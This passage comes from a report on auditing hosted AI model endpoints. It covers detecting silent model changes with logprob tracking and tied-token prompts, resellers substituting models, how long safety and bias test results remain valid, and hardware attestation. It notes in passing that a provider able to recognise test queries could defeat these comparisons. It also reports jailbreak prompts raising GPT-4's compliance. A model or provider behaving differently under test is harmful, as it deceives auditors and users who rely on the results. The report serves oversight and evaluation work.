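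Logprob tracking could also detect much smaller changes than the other methods. When Chauvin and colleagues removed some of a model's weights, logprob tracking reliably detected a loss of about 0.1%, while the algebra questions detected the change only when about 6% were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. Logprob tracking also detected fine-tuning on a single example. None of the methods did well at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added numbers, and which changed the model far less in these tests. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the results apply to the much larger models behind most commercial endpoints.

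### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, querying them hourly for more than four months in 2025. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 answers with the 24 before them and recorded a suspected change if *S* was above 1.0 and exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. A value of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. This is a large shift, so the monitoring was much less sensitive than the laboratory results might suggest.

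| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of an endpoint, so the number of separate events may be slightly lower. But the true number of changes could be much higher, because the thresholds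 filtered out small ones.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, partly because providers other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure contributed almost three quarters of the monitoring time. The result still shows that publishing a model's weights does not prevent hosted copies from changing.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints produced no alarms. One was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that returned 129 different system fingerprints the following spring. The two studies covered different months, but together they suggest that most new fingerprints reflect differences between servers that have little effect on the output. Azure also hosts GPT-4o, and one of its two suspected changes was to that model, so a result from OpenAI's own endpoint may not hold for the same model on Azure.

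Ristea and Mavroudis are more pessimistic about such methods, arguing that the variation they recorded defeats any approach that treats the distribution of outputs as a direct stand-in for the model. The quiet OpenAI endpoints suggest that averaging over a day and setting a high threshold filters out much of this noise but can miss small changes.

Few endpoints allow logprob tracking. Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint on OpenRouter, and 164 of the 710 that answered (23%) returned logprobs. Providers can also restrict access later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter. This prevented one-token queries through OpenRouter, though they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

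### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al.) describes B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the answers. It relies on border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

If only two tokens have a realistic chance and their logits differ by *d*, the probability of the higher one is

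*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

When two candidate tokens have equal logits, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. Suppose an update to the model raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge number of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%. The endpoint used to give two answers and now practically always gives one, so a handful of queries will reveal the change.

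An ordinary prompt is useless for detecting an update at low temperature. If the leading token's logit is ahead by 2, the model will output that token every time, before and after the update.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure how easy a change is to detect by a signal-to-noise ratio, which for two tokens comes to

SNR² = *p*(1 − *p*) *c*² / *T*²

where *c* is the amount by which the change moves the two logits apart. As *T* approaches zero, dividing by *T*² makes the ratio larger. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially, which more than cancels this growth, and the ratio falls to zero. With an exact tie, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter and the ratio grows without limit.

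Exact ties between logits are common in practice, even though logits can take so many values that ties should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties to rounding and to fluctuations in the logits. The variation that makes word-for-word comparison fail also makes prompts that produce ties easy to find. The tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, keeps those that get more than one answer, and then sends each of those 50 times to establish a reference.

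The experiments measured how far the token frequencies had moved from the reference and averaged the result over five prompts. In theory, the tester could instead raise an alarm whenever a token appears on one date but not on the other, but with few queries this would often cause false alarms. If an endpoint has not changed and its two tokens are still tied, three queries will all return the same token a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, at least one false alarm would occur about 76% of the time.

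This version scored an AUC of 0.9 on altered copies of nine open models, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. It scored 0.87 when the alteration was fine-tuning on a single example. When Chauvin and colleagues ran Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, it scored 0.88 but cost $67 a year. It had scored 0.670 in the earlier study, so the lower score partly reflects the settings.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. With up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of them. Doubling the prompts raised this to 76%, and including endpoints that can only be queried with reasoning on raised it to 78%. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excluded most of the leading models. They found no border inputs in 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's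 own endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2, but found many on other hosts of the same model.

The actual monitoring used an earlier set of 93 endpoints, of which 53 had border inputs. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on Anthropic's own API, which logprob tracking can't cover because Anthropic doesn't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues queried each endpoint once a day for 23 days and looked for shifts that lasted at least four days.

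They found eight changes. Only one has been publicly confirmed, though the 2025 study had no confirmations. Together AI's changelog shows that on 29 January it redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same month, so these two hosts may have done something similar. The remaining five changes have no public explanation.

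### Comparing an endpoint with a reference copy

Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they can show that it has changed since March but not that it was serving the advertised model then. If the model is open-weight, a tester can check this by downloading the weights and comparing the endpoint's answers with those of a local copy.

Model Equality Testing can make either comparison. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the endpoint and the copy are the same model, an answer from one should match an answer from the other about as often as two answers from the same source match each other. The statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

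MMD² = *E*[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + *E*[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2*E*[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

where *x* and *x*′ are answers from the endpoint, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the copy, *k* is the number of matching positions, and *E* denotes an average. A value near zero means that the tester has found no difference.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer from the endpoint for each prompt. The tester also generates many answers to that prompt with the local copy, then scores each answer by how unexpected its tokens are under the copy's predictions. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank among the copy's possible next tokens, with the most likely token ranked first.

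If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 37 of 100 local answers, its rank is 0.37. When the two models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quantized model may choose unexpected tokens more often, which would push the ranks towards 1. To measure the departure from an even spread, the tester sorts the *n* ranks from smallest to largest and computes

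ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ)²

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*-th smallest rank. The fraction inside the sum is where that rank would fall if the spread were perfectly even.

Zhu and colleagues report that, for the same number of queries, their test detected substitutions more often than maximum mean discrepancy did. They tested it on quantized and fine-tuned models, models with a hidden system prompt that weakened refusals, and completely different models. The test also works on ordinary user questions.

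Cai and colleagues examined several simpler checks and found most of them weak. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, and every one scored between 48% and 52%, which is about chance. Similar classifiers in earlier work had scored about 98% when the models were unrelated. Benchmarks were not much better, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on the general-knowledge test MMLU at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits. Asking a model what it is can reveal its family, but models correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time.

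| Method | What the endpoint must return | What the tester compares it with | Smallest change detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logprob tracking | Logprobs | Its earlier answers | Fine-tuning on one example |
| B3IT | Text | Its earlier answers | Fine-tuning on one example |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | Its earlier answers or a local copy | 8-bit quantization of some large models, but often missed in smaller ones |
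| Rank-based uniformity test | Text | A local copy | 4-bit quantization of a 9-billion-parameter model |
| Text classifier | Text | Sample texts from each candidate model | A different size of the same model, but not 8-bit quantization |
| Direct logprob comparison | Logprobs | A local copy | Quantization, if hardware differences do not hide it |

The figures in the last column come from experiments with different models and numbers of queries, so they rank the methods only roughly. All the methods do worse when only some of the answers come from a changed model, as in a staged rollout. When a fifth of the answers in Cai and colleagues' experiment came from the 8-bit copy, Model Equality Testing did no better than chance.

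Cai and colleagues consider logprobs the strongest evidence available from software, but not accurate enough on their own. They compared a reference model across different processors and software, where the logprobs of the same weights already disagree slightly. Logprob tracking can still work because it compares an endpoint with itself and averages many answers, so a constant difference between the host's hardware and the tester's does not matter. However, it can't establish which model the endpoint was originally serving.

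Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models, so they can only compare an endpoint's behaviour with its past behaviour or with that of another endpoint. A provider that can recognise test queries can defeat any of these comparisons, so firmer evidence would have to come from hardware or cryptographic proof.

### Resellers

A tester who reaches a model through a reseller has to trust another company as well as the developer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models, often in countries that the developers do not serve, and do not document where their answers come from. Among papers from two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that called language models through an API, and 21 of these used a shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed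 peer review.

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google's own endpoint for Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly, while the resellers' versions answered about 37% correctly. Some of the resellers' harmfulness scores were lower than the official model's, and others were nearly twice as high. A safety researcher who used one of these services could have tested a different model and wrongly concluded that the official one was safer or more dangerous than it was.

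Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting to investigate which models the resellers were serving. This method compares an endpoint's answers to specially written questions with the typical answers of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the check, and another three gave answers noticeably far from the official model's. Fingerprinting is probabilistic, so a match with a cheaper model suggests substitution but does not prove it. A poor benchmark score is even weaker evidence, because a faulty setup could also cause it.

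Three popular services can't represent all 17, and the results don't cover established hosts that document their sources. An endpoint that passed the check could also have switched models the next day. For a safety assessment, the simplest remedy is to use the developer's own endpoint and name it in the report. The same remedy applies to the many results that people now attribute to a model without saying how they accessed it.

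### Has the change affected safety?

A detector that responds to every change will often flag changes that don't affect safety. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate new weights from new processors, because either can affect whether a result can be reproduced. One of the 2025 alarms, at Chutes, occurred when the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer. The 2026 alarm at Together AI occurred because the host had replaced the whole model, so any earlier safety result for that model name no longer applied. Neither method can tell these two cases apart without further investigation.

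More worryingly, a change that matters for safety may not trigger an alarm. The prompt "x" is harmless, so a safety filter will normally let it through. If a provider removed the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, the logprobs after "x" could stay the same. The new classifier on Fable 5 would probably have gone unnoticed too, and so would a change to the model that answers blocked requests.

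Changes to the weights are easier to detect. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, and training on one subject affects answers on others. Even training that weakened only the model's refusals would probably change the probabilities after "x". An alarm would not show what the training had done, and a small LoRA update might not trigger one.

Repeating the safety test is the direct way to check for a change, but it can detect only fairly large ones. The assessor who counted 392 refusals out of 400 in March had 8 failures. If the same test gave 15 failures in September, the difference could easily be due to chance. It would take about 20 failures to reach the usual 5% significance level. A model could become twice as likely to comply with dangerous requests, and a repeat of the test would probably miss it. Logprob tracking might detect the retraining responsible, for a few cents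 a year, but it could not show that the retraining had affected refusals.

The two kinds of test work better together. Chauvin and colleagues suggest tracking logprobs as a cheap first check and investigating further when it detects a change. For safety claims, the assessor should also send a small set of dangerous requests at regular intervals, because only these will test the filters. If the logprobs stay steady while the refusals change, the filters are a likely cause. If both change, the assessor should suspect the weights or the system prompt and repeat the whole safety test.

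To make later comparisons possible, an assessor has to collect reference answers on the day of the original test. A few dozen answers to "x", or to a handful of border inputs, cost almost nothing to collect. Without them, a later tester can still recreate the reference for an open-weight model from its files and published settings, but may have nothing to compare a closed model with.

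## How long does a test of an endpoint stay true?

Reference answers let a later tester notice that an endpoint has changed. An assessor also wants to know a result's temporal validity, which is how long the result still describes what the endpoint returns. That depends on how often providers change the endpoint and how much the changes affect the tested property. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers who gave hosted models the same test months apart.

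### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, made the first well-known comparison of this kind. An earlier project, *ChatLog* (2023), had recorded ChatGPT's answers to standard benchmarks every day and every month, and mostly found shifts below 5%. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found much larger ones. The results for GPT-4 include:

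| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctly judged whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered them when a jailbreak prompt was added | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Gave an opinion on survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once extra text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |

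Randomness explains little of this. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the survey questions changed between the two versions, whereas answers from two runs of the same version differed on only 2.8% (March) or 7.0% (June).

The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the study showed changed behaviour rather than lost capability, though many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. For example, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail even when the program was correct. The first version of the study also asked only about prime numbers. The essay reports a test of 500 composite numbers, which found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite".

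Chen and colleagues' final version includes composite numbers, and the March model still scores 84%. That result and the essay's may both be right, because they used different composites. The essay's test left out those with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, so many were multiples of 2 or 5, which are easy to recognize. The June model got about half of the numbers right because it called 98.7% of them composite. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself said it is very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

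How long a safety result stays true depends partly on whether it measures a model's capabilities or its behaviour. According to the essay, a model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training that the developer never repeats. Its behaviour is shaped by cheaper fine-tuning, which developers do regularly. A measurement of capability should therefore stay true for longer, as long as the provider keeps the same underlying model. Refusal rates measure behaviour, and someone who relied on the March figure for sensitive questions would have been wrong by a factor of four in June, though the model had become more cautious.

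Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots with different names, so their study can't show that a fixed name changed.

### One audit on three dates

Facchini did test a fixed model name twice. In the test, a model plays a venture capitalist who reads a short pitch for a language-learning tool and decides whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stays the same, but the founder's name and university vary. Each of the 36 names suggests a gender and one of six origins, and the six universities are an elite and a less famous one from each of three countries. Each model judged all 216 combinations 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per model.

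Facchini ran the audit on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and five weeks after that with five additional pitches, making 248,400 calls in total. Of the four models in the first round, only gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name for a second test. The table gives its results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is a small effect.

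| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name (compared with White American) | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
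| Chinese university (compared with American) | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects found that the pattern in September 2026 differed from the one a year earlier (p = 0.005). It is harder to say which effects changed. The premium for French names clearly disappeared if every answer counts as independent, but answers about the same name tend to resemble each other, and only six of the names are French. When Facchini treated the names as the units of analysis and corrected for nine comparisons, no single change was significant.

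The October run gives a rough idea of the model's ordinary variation. For six of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least twice as large as the change over the following five weeks. For the other three, the two changes were closer in size, so they may reflect only variation between runs.

Facchini also retested four newer models after five weeks, each under an unchanged model name. The DeepSeek and Mistral models showed no significant change. Claude Fable 5.1's elite premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and the rise remained significant after correction, even with names as the units of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had changed nearly as much within the September run, rising from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Because Facchini retested each model only once, he can't say whether Claude's rise was a lasting change or noise.

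The cause of the change in GPT-4.1 is unknown. The questions didn't change, since the prompt files from both years were identical byte for byte. OpenAI may have changed how it serves the model or replaced the model behind the name. The 2025 records don't include the model name that the API returned, so the claim that GPT-4.1 gave those answers rests on the code that sent the requests. The comparison also covers only one model and one task, and the size of a bias in investment decisions may be more or less stable than a refusal rate.

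Other researchers have seen behaviour change while the model's name stayed the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports on a Claude 4.6 model whose name Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One component of its bias halved after June while another stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper warns that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior" and advises researchers to record the date of every test as well as the model name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The provider could redirect that name, so the model itself may have been different.

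### When the property outlasts the model

Facchini found a positive elite premium in all 16 model-runs (tests of one model on one date) of the original pitch, across five providers, though its size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. He suggests that the models share this preference because their developers train them on similar data, which reflect investors' past choices.

Facchini uses this to develop a theory he calls evidence anchoring. How long an audit result can serve as evidence depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on who controls changes to the model. A company that runs downloaded weights decides when to change them, so an ordinary audit works. With a hosted model, the provider decides. If a bias also belongs to the whole class, it persists when the provider replaces the model, but the evidence about its size applies only to the old one.

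Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others. In its 2026 successor, that gap shrank to about €9,000, but the gap in the share of founders who got any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts among funded founders would have reported an improvement. Mistral's *d* rose from 0.23 to 0.51 because the new model's amounts varied much less, even though the gap in euros fell slightly.

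The theory fits these results partly because Facchini developed it after seeing the first two rounds. Before the October round, he fixed one prediction, that the premium would be positive for all 36 pairings of six models and six pitches. It held for 33 after correction, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The strict prediction therefore failed, though the general tendency is strong. Facchini has also tested only one of the theory's four combinations, hosted models with a property that the whole class shares.

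He proposes auditing whole classes of models as one way to address the problem. This seems more useful for warnings than for reassurance. If every model so far has favoured graduates of elite universities, a company should assume that the next one will too until somebody shows otherwise. But a claim that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests depends on the size of the effect, which doesn't carry over from one model to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared adjacent generations of open chat models on trust benchmarks and found an average change of 8 percentage points, compared with about 2 expected from chance under a simplified statistical model. The newer generation did worse in nearly half of the 40 comparisons, so an assessor can't assume that a successor is at least as safe.

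### How much notice do providers give?

Facchini read the public documents and terms of the five providers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The table shows what these companies said on 29 October 2026 about retiring generally available models.

| Provider or host | Stated notice | Notice given for a model in the audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
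| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only the removal date is known |
| Google | None | 3.5 months |

In both cases Facchini could check, the provider gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1, which it plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but they show that an auditor can't treat the stated period as a guarantee.

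None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the provider will announce changes to it, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. For example, Anthropic's 60 days appear in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Large customers may negotiate better terms, which Facchini could not see. He was the only person who coded the documents, with help from a language model, but he published a table of the passages so that others can check his coding.

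The notice periods also concern retirement and replacement. Providers seldom give a date for changes to how they serve an unchanged model. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but Facchini found no document showing that such a change occurred between his two tests of GPT-4.1.

### An estimate from the rate of change

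Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring of log probabilities allows a rough estimate of how long an endpoint stays the same. They recorded 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes occur independently and at random, at a constant rate *λ*, the probability that an endpoint has not changed after *t* years is

*P*(no change) = e^(−*λt*)

With *λ* = 0.86, about 81% of endpoints would be unchanged after three months and 42% after a year. Half would have changed after a little under ten months.

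OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such changes is 3/6.9, or about 0.43 per endpoint per year. Even at that limit, about 65% of endpoints would be unchanged after a year.

These figures depend on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that the 37 alarms match the real changes, but some alarms may be false, and the high threshold probably caused the monitoring to miss some changes. If half the alarms were false and the monitoring missed nothing, the rate would be 0.43, and 65% of endpoints would go a year without a change. If every alarm was real but the monitoring caught only half the changes, the rate would be 1.73, and only 18% of endpoints would go a year without a change.

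The formula also uses the same rate for every endpoint. At 0.86 changes a year, OpenAI's endpoints should have produced about six alarms. They produced none, which would have about a 0.3% chance of happening at that rate. OpenAI's rate is therefore probably lower than average, at least for changes large enough to detect. Differences in rate between endpoints affect long forecasts more than short ones. Suppose that half of all endpoints never change and the other half change 1.73 times a year, so the average is still 0.86. After three months, 82% would be unchanged, almost the same as if every endpoint had the average rate. After a year, 59% would be unchanged, instead of 42%.

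It is especially doubtful that endpoints from a single provider change independently. If OpenAI updated the software behind all its models at once, its 19 endpoints would change together. In the worst case, they count as one endpoint monitored for 0.36 years, their average monitoring time, and the upper limit on the rate of change rises from 0.43 to about 8 changes a year. The absence of alarms is then only weak evidence of long-term stability.

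A constant rate is also a guess. The monitoring ran only from June to December 2025 and covered each endpoint for less than three months on average, so the one-year figures extend well beyond the data. Providers may make more changes when they release new models or run short of processors.

Even a correct estimate would measure how often endpoints change, not how often test results become outdated. Many changes don't affect the tested property. If only a fraction *q* of changes affect it, and these also occur at random, results become outdated at the rate *λq*. If *q* were one quarter, about 81% of results would still hold after a year, the same as the share of endpoints that would be unchanged after three months. Nobody has measured *q* for refusals or any other safety property, and it surely depends on the property and the kind of change. The estimate could also miss changes that matter,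 since a new safety filter could make a measured refusal rate outdated without setting off a log-probability alarm.

### Why the measurements of OpenAI disagree

Findings on OpenAI's endpoints seem to differ. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes, Facchini found a different pattern of bias in GPT-4.1 after a year, and Ristea and Mavroudis collected 163 distinct system fingerprints from the same GPT-4.1 snapshot in two months.

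The difference in dates explains much of the conflict. Chauvin and colleagues stopped monitoring in December 2025, about three months into the year between Facchini's tests. OpenAI could have changed something in the remaining nine months, which would be consistent with both results. Ristea and Mavroudis collected their fingerprints during those nine months, between March and May 2026, but the codes varied so much that a real change would have been hard to detect.

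The studies also measured different things. The monitoring flagged only large shifts in token probabilities. The largest shift Facchini found was 0.3 standard deviations in the amounts of money given to certain founders, averaged over thousands of answers. A small change in how OpenAI serves the model could produce that shift while staying well below the monitoring's alarm threshold. The fingerprints probably reflect differences between servers more than differences in the answers.

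The simplest explanation that fits all three is that OpenAI kept the same weights but changed how it served them, which had small effects on behaviour. Part of the difference Facchini found may also be ordinary variation between runs, which he could not measure, or OpenAI may have replaced the weights in 2026. Deciding between these explanations would require running the monitoring and the audit on the same endpoint over the same period.

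### When to test again

An assessor can repeat a test at fixed intervals, when the provider announces a change, or when monitoring detects one.

Retesting at fixed intervals requires no cooperation from the provider and can catch any change that affects the test results, including a change to a filter. However, a change can go undetected until the next test. The table shows the average share of time an endpoint would differ from the version last tested, if changes occur at random and the provider never reverses them.

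| Interval between tests | At 0.86 changes a year | At 0.43 changes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 33% | 19% |
| Three months | 10% | 5% |
| One month | 4% | 2% |

A full audit can be expensive to repeat every month, and frequent testing produces false alarms. If the comparisons were independent, twelve a year at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

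Retesting after an announcement focuses effort on known changes. With enough notice, an assessor can test the successor before customers have to use it. Google's redirect of Gemini 3.7 Flash left no time for that, because the changelog entry Facchini cites described requests as already redirected. Announcements also depend on the provider's honesty and its view of which changes are worth mentioning. An assessor who relied on them alone would have had no reason to retest Claude Fable 5.1 in October.

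Monitoring can shorten the delay to about a day at very little cost, though it misses changes to filters and flags some harmless changes. Facchini recommends treating a changed fingerprint as a reason for a new audit, but OpenAI's fingerprints change too often for that. A change in log probabilities or in the outputs for border inputs is a better trigger.

Each method catches many of the changes that the others miss. Suppose, for illustration, that announcements and monitoring together reveal three quarters of all changes, and that the assessor retests promptly each time. The rate of unnoticed changes then falls from 0.86 to about 0.22 a year. With a yearly test as well, the endpoint would differ from the tested one about 10% of the time, the same as with a test every three months but no announcements or monitoring. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, an assessor should assume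 that a smaller share of changes is revealed and test more often.

### Making the second test comparable

A later test is useful only if the assessor can tell a change in the model from a change in the measurement. Facchini could rule out a change in the prompt because he had kept the exact files. Kaplan points out that when an AI judge scores the answers, its errors largely cancel out in a comparison if it makes the same errors both times. But a judge that is itself a hosted model may have changed between tests. An assessor who has kept the original answers can avoid this problem by having the judge score both sets on the same day.

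A model tested with reasoning on can have a fault that shows only with reasoning off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the share grew. A provider that shortened a model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a fault that an earlier test had missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. This matters for hosted models because how often they reason can change. The Claude 4.6 model in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reasoned before 59% of its answers in June but before all of them in a later set-up meant to recover the June results.

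Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differ by chance. The nearest equivalent for an endpoint is to run the test twice on the first day. Facchini's GPT-5.6 Sol results show why the second run is worthwhile.

If the second test finds no significant difference, the assessor should state how large a change the test could have missed. Suppose the March test of 400 dangerous requests had 8 failures and the September test had 10. The failure rate rose by half a percentage point, which is well within chance. But the 95% interval for the change extends to an increase of about 2.5 points, so the true rate could have more than doubled. The assessor could fairly write, "We found no significant change between March and September, and can rule out an increase of more than about 2.5 percentage points."

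## Can a provider prove which model it is serving?

An assessor who relies on retests and monitoring has to guess what happens on the provider's servers. The provider could remove much of this guesswork by sending evidence with its answers.

Suppose an auditor tested the secret weights of a model, "m-1", on the provider's premises in March and recorded their hash, *h*. In September, a customer wants to know whether an answer came from those weights. A signed statement from the provider wouldn't settle the question, because it comes from the party that might be cheating, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. Better evidence can come from protected hardware, a mathematical proof, or someone who repeats part of the computation.

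### Attestation step by step

Some processors can run a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Engineers call this a trusted execution environment. Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) can join it. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint on such hardware, and Ristea and Mavroudis add a signature on every answer. Together, the procedure is:

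1. The provider publishes the code of its serving program, but not the weights. Anyone can then compute the measurement, a hash of the software, that an honest machine should report.
2. As the machine starts, the processor measures the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. A program in the start-up code then checks the rest of the disk.
3. The processor sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
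4. The serving program hashes the weights and confirms that the result is *h*.
5. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected memory.
6. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the program's public key. The chip maker vouches for the key behind this signature.
7. The customer's software checks the report, compares the measurement with the expected one, and accepts only answers signed with the program's key.

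In this design, the measurement covers the software, and the software checks the hash of the weights. If the provider retrained m-1 in April, the software would compute a different hash. If the provider edited the software to skip that check, the measurement would change. Customers can't compute *h* because the weights are secret, so they need to get it from the auditor.

Protected hardware slows a model down, partly because data has to be copied between protected and ordinary memory. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one H100, a Hopper GPU. Throughput fell by 15% when the machine handled one request at a time. With 64 at once, it fell by less than 3%, but the first token still took 16% longer to arrive. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured a 4–8% throughput loss on the same type of GPU, which shrank as batches and inputs grew.

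Newer results vary more. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21% longer for Mistral-7B and 27–30% longer for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report throughput losses on the newer B200 of 1–3% with a well-configured system and 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but the gap between their two results suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. Attestation itself adds almost no overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that adds attestation to a protected machine and reports no further slowdown.

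Companies can already rent the hardware, and Google Cloud documents how to set up a protected virtual machine with a GPU. But Ristea and Mavroudis write that the key management needed for an attested service for a leading closed model at commercial scale does not yet exist for AI. The endpoint that Cai and colleagues demonstrate serves Llama-3-8B, whose weights anyone can download.

### What an attested answer leaves open

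Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. Song lists the maker's root keys, the chip's built-in software, and side channels (leaks through things like timing) as possible points of failure. Researchers have broken such hardware protections before, and a provider has physical access to its machines. Anyone who extracted a valid signing key could forge a report for software the machine never ran. Attestation also limits a service to particular chips, and according to Song, it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

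Ristea and Mavroudis add that the scheme can't protect against a provider that controls the entire attestation system. For instance, if customers get the expected measurement from the provider's website, the provider can replace both the program and the published measurement.

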